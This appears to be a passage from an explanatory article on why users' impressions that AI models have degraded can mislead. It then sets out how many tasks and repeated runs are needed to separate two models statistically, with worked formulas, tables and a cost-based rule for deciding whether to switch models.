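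Chen and colleagues later added 500 non-prime numbers to their own test, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%. The two results probably differ because Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with small factors, while Chen and colleagues chose theirs at random. About 82% of the non-prime numbers in their range are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which is easy to check, so the March version could have recognised many of them while failing on the harder ones that Narayanan and Kapoor used.

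The June version had also stopped explaining its reasoning, even when the prompt asked for it. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this change in behaviour doesn't show that the model had lost an ability. The distinction is sound, but a user whose old prompts no longer worked was still worse off.

The coding result was weaker evidence because Chen and colleagues ran each answer exactly as the model had written it. Any text around the code made the answer fail, even if the code itself was correct, and the June version often added such text.

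Nobody showed that these changes were what users had noticed. James Zou, one of the researchers, told Scientific American in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse in general.

OpenAI reached a similarly mixed conclusion about its coding agent, Codex, in October 2025. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), the Codex team reports finding several small faults and gradual changes in behaviour, but no single large fault that would explain a steady decline. Many complaints never reach even a mixed conclusion. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, for example, one user reported back that they couldn't tell whether the problem had been fixed.

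### Why impressions go wrong

Expectation is the best-documented source of error. The programmers in METR's first trial expected AI to save 24% of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20%, so using it barely changed their minds. Conversely, someone who has just read that a model has become worse is likely to notice its next mistake and blame the decline.

People may judge an answer more generously if they know it comes from a company they admire or a subscription they pay a lot for. This is one reason preference arenas hide the models' names.

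A new model usually seems better at first because its successes are surprising. As people use it more, they find its limits. Willison, in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren’t convinced* (2023), thought this was a more likely explanation for the complaints about GPT-4 than a real decline.

People also give a model harder tasks as they come to trust it. Suppose a model solves 80% of ordinary tasks and 40% of hard ones. If a fifth of someone's tasks are hard, the model will succeed 72% of the time. If half become hard, it will succeed 60% of the time. The user sees a decline, although the model hasn't changed. This may be part of what happened to Vanik.

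Changed settings can have the opposite effect, making a real decline look like a fault in the model. The Claude Code user who didn't know about the new effort level could easily have concluded that Opus 4.6 was a bad model.

### How chance produces convincing stories

Unlike these errors, which all affect what one person believes, selective reporting affects what everyone else hears, and it can create a false impression even if each person reports honestly.

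Suppose two models are equally good, and 1,000 people each try both on five prompts, picking a winner every time. The chance that the first model wins all five is 1 in 32. The second model has the same chance, so about 1 in 16 people, or roughly 60 of the 1,000, will pick the same model all five times.

| Result | People out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| One model wins 5–0 | about 62 |
| One model wins 4–1 | about 313 |
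| One model wins 3–2 | 625 |

The 62 people who saw a clean sweep have more to post about than the 625 with a close result, and about 31 of the 62 will say that the first model is far better. Anyone who reads only those 31 posts will find them persuasive, because the writers all agree without knowing each other.

Suppose 1,000 people each compare two models five times. If the models are equally good, about 31 people will see the first model win 5–0 and about 31 will see it lose 5–0. If the first model is better and wins 60% of the time, about 78 will see it win 5–0 and only 10 will see it lose 5–0. A reader who could count both kinds of post would see the difference. Someone who sees only one kind and doesn't know how many people tried the models can't tell the two situations apart.

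Collections of complaints don't show how many users noticed no change. The AI Downside's *'It Answers in Poetry Now'* (2026) gathers a week of Reddit posts from people who thought Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT had become wordier and less reliable, and infers a real regression in how the models communicate. The article includes some dissent, but the site that published it documents the harms of AI. Online complaints are more useful when their number changes suddenly, as it did on 29 August 2025, though a popular post or news story can also cause a surge.

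### Better ways to judge from use

Hiding the models' names keeps brand and expectations from influencing the ratings. METR couldn't do this because people know whether they are using AI, but someone comparing two models can. A small program can choose one of the models at random for each job and reveal its name only after the user has rated the result. Both models should run in the same harness. The user may still recognise a model by its speed or style, so they should also record any guess about which one it was. If the guesses are mostly right, the ratings are no longer blind.

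Writing down a prediction before trying a new model makes it harder to explain away a surprise. Someone might write, "I expect to correct its work half as often, and if I don't, I'll keep the old one." They then need to count the corrections. The developers in METR's trial made their forecasts in advance, so the researchers could see that the developers' beliefs had hardly changed.

To detect a decline, people can save some prompts and rerun them on a schedule. The tasks stay the same, so the results can't be affected by users trying harder tasks over time. Even public tasks that have leaked into training data are useful for this, because the same model has the same advantage every time.

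*Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes a public tracker that runs Claude Code on 50 SWE-Bench Pro tasks a day. With so few tasks, the pass rate has to change by about 14 points in one day's results, or about 5 points in a week's, before the tracker treats the change as statistically significant. The instruction that lowered Claude's score by 3% lasted only four days, so a tracker of this size would almost certainly have missed it.

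Larger faults are easier to find. In an online discussion of a daily tracker in January 2026, Thariq of the Claude Code team confirmed that a harness fault had affected Claude Code from 26 to 28 January. Even so, a co-author of SWE-bench suggested that the tracker run 300 tasks five or ten times a day.

Running the saved prompts in two places also helps to locate a fault. In March 2026, someone who sent them through both Claude Code and the API could have seen that only Claude Code got worse, which would have ruled out the model. This comparison would not have worked in August 2025, when the API itself was faulty. But two of the three faults didn't affect Claude on other companies' cloud services, so someone could have compared the API with those services instead.

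None of this helps much without a record of what was running. For each job, the user should note the date, the exact version of the model and harness, the effort level and any changes to the instructions. For Claude Code, it would also have helped to note whether the session had been idle for an hour. Programs can save most of this automatically, but the logs may not last. According to the audit, Claude Code deletes old sessions after a few weeks unless the user changes a setting, so most people who suspected a decline had only their memories to compare with.

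### Measuring how well users notice a change

A company that makes a coding tool could test how well people detect a real change by recruiting several thousand volunteers and warning them that the tool might change during the next two months. It would randomly assign them to four groups and make each change without saying when. One group would get no change, another a slightly weaker model and a third a much weaker one. The fourth would keep the same model but be told falsely that the company had switched to a cheaper one. The company would measure the size of each real decline beforehand with its own tests, then ask the volunteers every week whether the tool had become better, worse or neither.

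The results might look like this:

| Group | Say that the tool has become worse |
|---|---|
| No change | 20% |
| Slightly weaker model | 24% |
| Much weaker model | 60% |
| No change, but a false notice | 45% |

In that case, people would usually notice a large decline but often miss a small one, and a rumour would produce far more complaints than a small decline. The experiment should also include groups given better models, since people may notice a loss more quickly than an improvement.

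The group with no change is needed to show how many complaints to expect when nothing is wrong. Suppose a large fault affects 50 users out of 1,000. At the rates in the table, 30 of those 50 would complain, but so would 190 of the other 950. The total would be 220, compared with 200 if there were no fault, and about six in seven of the complaints would be mistaken. A company could easily dismiss that increase as noise, even though most of the affected users had noticed the fault.

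The company could also count how often people in each group interrupted the agent, as Vanik did. If interruptions rose in the group with the slightly weaker model while its members reported no change, companies would judge models better by tracking users' behavior than by asking for their opinions.

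## How many tasks and repeated runs does it take to separate two models?

A team runs two models on 40 private tasks. Model A passes 28 and model B passes 24, so A leads 70% to 60%. Practitioners disagree about whether a test this small can justify choosing A.

Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks because, it argues, changes to a new agent tend to have large effects, which a small test can detect. It adds that a mature agent may need more. Husain and Shankar (2026), in *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, advise that a check with one simple rule may need only a few examples, while a set for repeated use often grows to 100 or more. They size the set to cover every important workflow and known failure. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates that reliably detecting a 3-point gap could take 969 questions, and suggests at least 1,000 for a new benchmark.

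The number of tasks needed depends largely on the gap between the two models' scores. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) took small samples from large benchmarks and checked how often a sample ranked two models in the same order as the full set. For models 2 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, no method of choosing 10 questions got the order right more than 65% of the time. With 500 questions, even a random sample was right more than 90% of the time. One method could usually rank models more than 4 points apart from 10 questions, but it chose the questions using other models' results on the full benchmark, which a team won't have for its own tasks.

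### A ten-point lead on 40 tasks

The 40 tasks are a sample of the work the team might give a model, and another 40 would probably have produced a different gap. If the team treats the two scores as separate samples, the standard error of the gap is

SE = √[(*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)) / *n*]

Here *a* and *b* are the pass rates of models A and B, and *n* is the number of tasks each model attempted. If *a* is 0.70, *b* is 0.60 and *n* is 40, the standard error of the gap is 10.6 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 21 points, either side of the measured 10-point gap. Model A could therefore be anything from 11 points worse than model B to 31 points better.

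The team can do better than this because both models attempted the same tasks.

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 21 tasks | 7 tasks |
| A fails | 3 tasks | 9 tasks |

Only the ten tasks that split the models help to show which is better. The paired standard error uses them directly:

SE = √[(*s* − *d*²) / *n*]

The share of tasks that only one of the two models solves is *s* = 0.25, and the gap between their scores is *d* = 0.10. The standard error falls to 7.7 points, so the interval for the gap narrows to about 15 points either side, from −5 to +25.

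Both intervals rely on an approximation that is poor when few tasks split the models. An exact version of McNemar's test avoids it. If the models were equally good, each split task would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. Ten tosses give seven or more heads 17% of the time, and seven or more tails just as often, so two equally good models would divide ten split tasks 7–3 or more unevenly about a third of the time (two-sided *p* = 0.34). *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, uses the exact test whenever fewer than 25 tasks split the models.

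A *p*-value of 0.34 doesn't mean the models are equal, or that there is a 34% chance they are. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) prefer Bayesian methods for small tests, partly because these can give the probability that one model is better. Their simplest method, which ignores the pairing, gives A an 82% chance of being better than B. A similar calculation using only the ten split tasks gives 89%. Both figures assume the team had no reason to favour either model beforehand.

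### How many tasks a gap requires

Before writing more tasks, the team can estimate how many it needs. The usual target is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. A formula published by the statistician R. J. Connor in 1987 gives the number for paired results:

*n* = [1.96√*s* + 0.84√(*s* − *d*²)]² / *d*²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 sets the power, while *d* is now the true gap that the team wants to detect. If a quarter of tasks split the models, the formula gives these numbers:

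| True gap | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 47 |
| 10 points | 194 |
| 5 points | about 780 |
| 2 points | about 4,900 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed. Without pairing, even the 10-point gap would take about 350 tasks. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) applied a closely related formula to 40 comparisons between small open models. The benchmarks were large enough to reliably detect every gap above 5 points but none of 2 points or less, even though one benchmark has more than 10,000 questions. Pairing typically cut the number of questions needed by a little more than half.

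With 40 tasks, the exact test would detect a true 10-point gap only about 15% of the time. When it did, the measured gap would overstate the true one, because a lead must be at least six tasks, or 15 points, to be significant. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites such exaggeration as a reason to check a test's power before running it.

A test too small to show a statistically significant difference can still help a team choose between two models. If A really is 10 points better, it will score higher on a 40-task test about 87% of the time, score lower about 7% of the time, and tie otherwise. A team that has to pick one of two equally priced models today should pick the one that scored higher. Statistical significance matters more when the choice is expensive or hard to reverse, or someone wants to publish the claim that A is better.

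### More tasks or more runs

A new task can take hours to write, while rerunning an old one costs only the model's fee. Averaging over reruns evens out the differences between one run and the next. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of the same model on a Django task. Both began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched more widely and solved the task.

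The uncertainty in one model's score has two parts:

Var = (between-task variance + within-task variance / *k*) / *n*

Between-task variance measures how much the model's chance of passing differs from task to task. Within-task variance measures how much its results on the same task differ from run to run. If the team runs each of *n* tasks *k* times, the standard error of the model's average score is the square root of Var, the variance of that average. More runs per task reduce only the within-task part of Var, but more tasks reduce both parts.

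Suppose the variances are 0.15 and 0.08. The 0.08 is realistic because it would give a model's score on 500 tasks a standard deviation of about 1.3 points between runs, and Bjarnason and colleagues measured standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points.

| | Runs per model | Standard error of one score | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks, one run each | 40 | 7.6 points | 7.7 points |
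| 40 tasks, five runs each | 200 | 6.4 points | 5.3 points |
| 80 tasks, one run each | 80 | 5.4 points | 5.5 points |

For a single score, adding new tasks helps more than repeating the same ones, because the standard error can't fall below 6.1 points however many times the team repeats its 40 tasks.

Repeats are much more useful for comparing two models. Many tasks are hard for both, and this shared difficulty cancels out when the team subtracts one result from the other. Miller's formula for the paired gap is

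Var = (*t* + *v*/*k* + *w*/*k*) / *n*

The two models' within-task variances are *v* and *w*, and *t* is the variance across tasks of the difference between their chances of passing. In the 40-task example, the three add up to 0.24. If *v* and *w* are both 0.08, *t* is also 0.08, and run-to-run variation accounts for two thirds of the total. Running each of the 40 tasks five times would then reduce the uncertainty about as much as writing 40 more tasks and running all 80 once.

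This pattern seems to be common. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that run-to-run variation usually exceeded task variation in paired comparisons. The team should still average the five results for each task before calculating anything else. Treating the 200 runs as 200 separate tasks would give a standard error of 3.4 points for one model's score, when the correct figure is 6.4.

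The number of repeated runs needed also depends on whether the team cares about these particular tasks or about future work like them. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point gap on SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 runs of each agent, and a 1-point gap about 36, while a single run may be enough for a 10-point gap. Those figures treat the 500 tasks as fixed, so they apply to whether one agent would beat another on those tasks, not on different ones. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) concentrates its repeats much more narrowly, with 52 runs of each pairing it compares on a single task. This can measure variation on that task very precisely, but a team choosing a model for varied work would learn little about other tasks.

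The team doesn't have to repeat every task. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) consider a budget of 1,100 runs for 880 coding tasks. They run every task once and a random 220 a second time, then use the number of disagreements between the paired runs to judge how reliable the single runs are. In 15 of 16 setups, this gave narrower confidence intervals than allocating the runs at random, typically by 31%. These intervals also apply only to a fixed set of tasks and planned runs. The 40-task team could likewise rerun ten random tasks to see whether more repeats are worth paying for.

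Repeated runs also measure reliability. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds 75% of the time will succeed three times in a row only 42% of the time. Bjarnason and colleagues tested one agent that solved 34% of tasks on a typical first attempt and 53% at least once in five attempts, but only 16% all five times. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on business software. On one expense-claim task, an Opus model and a Qwen model would have looked equal if judged only by their best runs, which both scored 0.80, but the Qwen model could not repeat that score consistently.

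Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to remove variation between runs. One reason is that the change can alter the score. Another is that a model that would have passed a task 60% of the time may then always pass or always fail it, which turns the run-to-run variation into variation between tasks that repeats can't reduce. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs still differed at a temperature of zero.

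### Tasks from the same codebase

The formulas so far assume that each task is a separate piece of evidence. Five bug fixes from one codebase are not, because a model that copes well with its structure may do well on all five. The usual correction multiplies the variance by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

Here *m* is the number of tasks from each codebase, and *r* is the correlation between results on tasks from the same codebase. When two models are compared, the result for each task is the difference between their scores. If the 40 tasks come from eight codebases, five from each, and *r* is 0.2, the design effect is 1.8. The 40 tasks then provide only as much information as 22 unrelated ones, and the 15-point margin grows to about 20.

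Miller found that standard errors on a reading test were three times as large after accounting for many questions sharing the same passage. Kotawala compared two models that were 6.6 points apart on MMLU-Pro. Confirming that gap seemed to require only 432 questions, but much of the gap came from particular subjects. Allowing for that raised the number to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains.

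If all 40 tasks come from one codebase, no formula can show how the models would do on others. That may not matter to a team that maintains only that codebase, but a team with several should take a few tasks from each.

### Testing several models

Five models make ten pairs. If the models were all equally good and the ten comparisons were independent, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there would be at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. Comparisons that share a model are not independent, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%. Castillo's 21 estimates for the pelican drawings carried the same risk.

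The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, each must reach *p* = 0.005, and detecting a 10-point gap takes about 330 tasks instead of 194. A team that compares only its current model with each of the other four needs about 276. Or it can use the 40 tasks to choose a favourite and then test it against the current model on new tasks.

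Checking the results every few tasks and stopping as soon as they look significant also produces extra false alarms, because every check is another chance for one. Some statistical methods allow constant checking, but in Kotawala's analysis of MMLU-Pro they roughly doubled the number of questions needed. Fixing the number of tasks in advance is easier.

### Perfect scores on small tests

When a model passes 20 tasks out of 20, the usual standard error is zero, as if it could never fail. A better approach is to ask how high its failure rate could be before 20 straight passes became surprising. If the failure rate is *f*, the chance of 20 passes is (1 − *f*)²⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

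*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

A model that fails 14% of the time would still have a 1 in 20 chance of passing 20 separate tasks in a row. To rule out a failure rate above 1% with the same confidence, a team would need 299 straight passes on separate tasks. Twenty passes on one task would show only that the model handles that task reliably.

The usual formula for a 95% interval can also be inaccurate when scores are less extreme. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, its intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. For a single pass rate, they recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which still works well near 0% and 100%. For 20 passes out of 20, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

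### Errors that remain however many tasks there are

Statistical intervals cover only the kinds of variation the team has measured. According to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, changing only the computing resources available to an agent moved its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by up to 6 points. If the team ran A on a faster machine than B, adding tasks would narrow the interval but would not remove the machine's effect on the scores.

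The choice of prompt or LLM judge can also matter. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small. If that were true here, the 15-point margin of error would be 25 to 38 points. The team should run both models on the same machines in alternating order, and try a second wording or judge on some of the tasks to see whether the lead holds.

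### When a few tasks are enough

Most of these calculations are for two fairly similar models, and a very large gap takes fewer tasks to detect. If model A passes six tasks that model B fails, and B passes none that A fails, the exact test gives *p* = 0.03. Ten tasks will often be enough to reject a cheap model that can't do the work at all.

A few tasks can also expose a disqualifying failure. Suppose a team won't accept an agent that deletes customer records in more than 1% of jobs. The team can reject an agent that does so in two of 20 tasks, because an agent at the 1% limit would delete records that often in less than 2% of such tests. But 20 clean runs are far too few to show that an agent meets the limit.

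Wang points out that nobody would object to a sample of one if a model solved an important open problem. A team may have a smaller equivalent, such as a bug that its current model has failed to fix in 20 attempts. If a new model fixes it three times out of three, chance is a poor explanation, because two equally able models would produce that pattern about once in 1,771 times. Someone should still read the record of the work to check that the model did not find the answer online. The result also shows ability only on that bug, so the team would need to test other hard bugs to learn how far it extends.

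### Deciding whether to switch

The team cares whether A is better by enough to pay for itself. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, recommends setting the smallest worthwhile gap before the test, based on the costs and risks of the decision, and allowing "unresolved" as a verdict. Huang also shows that no fixed number of tasks suits every benchmark. Matching the full benchmark's verdict reliably enough took 15% of the tasks on AppWorld, where agents operate apps, but 90% on SWE-bench Verified.

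If B is the team's current model, the break-even gap is

*g* = (extra price + cost of extra waiting + *C*/*J*) / *L*

The price and waiting costs are per job. *C* is the one-off cost of switching, *J* is the number of jobs the team expects to run before it next changes models, and *L* is the cost of fixing a failed job. Suppose A costs 30 cents more per job and its slowness wastes 20 cents of a programmer's time on each one. Switching costs $3,000, which is 50 cents per job over 6,000 jobs, and a failed job costs $20 to fix. The total extra cost is $1 per job, so the break-even gap is $1 divided by $20, or 5 percentage points.

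| 95% interval for A's lead | Decision |
|---|---|
| Entirely above the break-even gap | Switch to A |
| Entirely below it | Keep B |
| Includes it | Unresolved, so rerun the existing tasks if that is cheap |

The team's interval runs from −5 to +25 points, so the result is unresolved. Running every task four more times on both models would add 320 runs, cost $1,280 at $4 per run, and cut the margin of error from 15 points to about 10. If the lead stayed at 10 points, the interval would still include 5 points.

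To detect a 10-point gap reliably, the team would need a much larger test with 154 new tasks. At three hours per task and $75 an hour, writing them would cost almost $35,000. If A is 10 points better, keeping B for 6,000 jobs would waste only $6,000. The larger test costs more than the mistake it would prevent, so the team should decide without it. If the team can easily switch back, it should try A, because its best estimate of A's lead is above 5 points. It should keep B if switching back would be slow or risky. A company with 100 times as many jobs should pay for the larger test.

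When the new model is cheaper or faster, the break-even gap can be negative, and the team needs to know only that the new model isn't much worse. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives a formula that suits this:

*n* = (1.645 + 0.84)² × *s* / *M*²

*M* is the largest loss the team would accept, and 1.645 replaces 1.96 because the team is guarding against an error in only one direction. If the two models are equally good and on a quarter of tasks one succeeds where the other fails, it takes about 620 tasks to show that the cheaper model is less than 5 points worse, or about 155 if the team can accept a 10-point loss. The paper uses the formula for a stricter claim, that neither model is better by more than the margin, but the formula provides only about 60% power for that claim, not the stated 80%.
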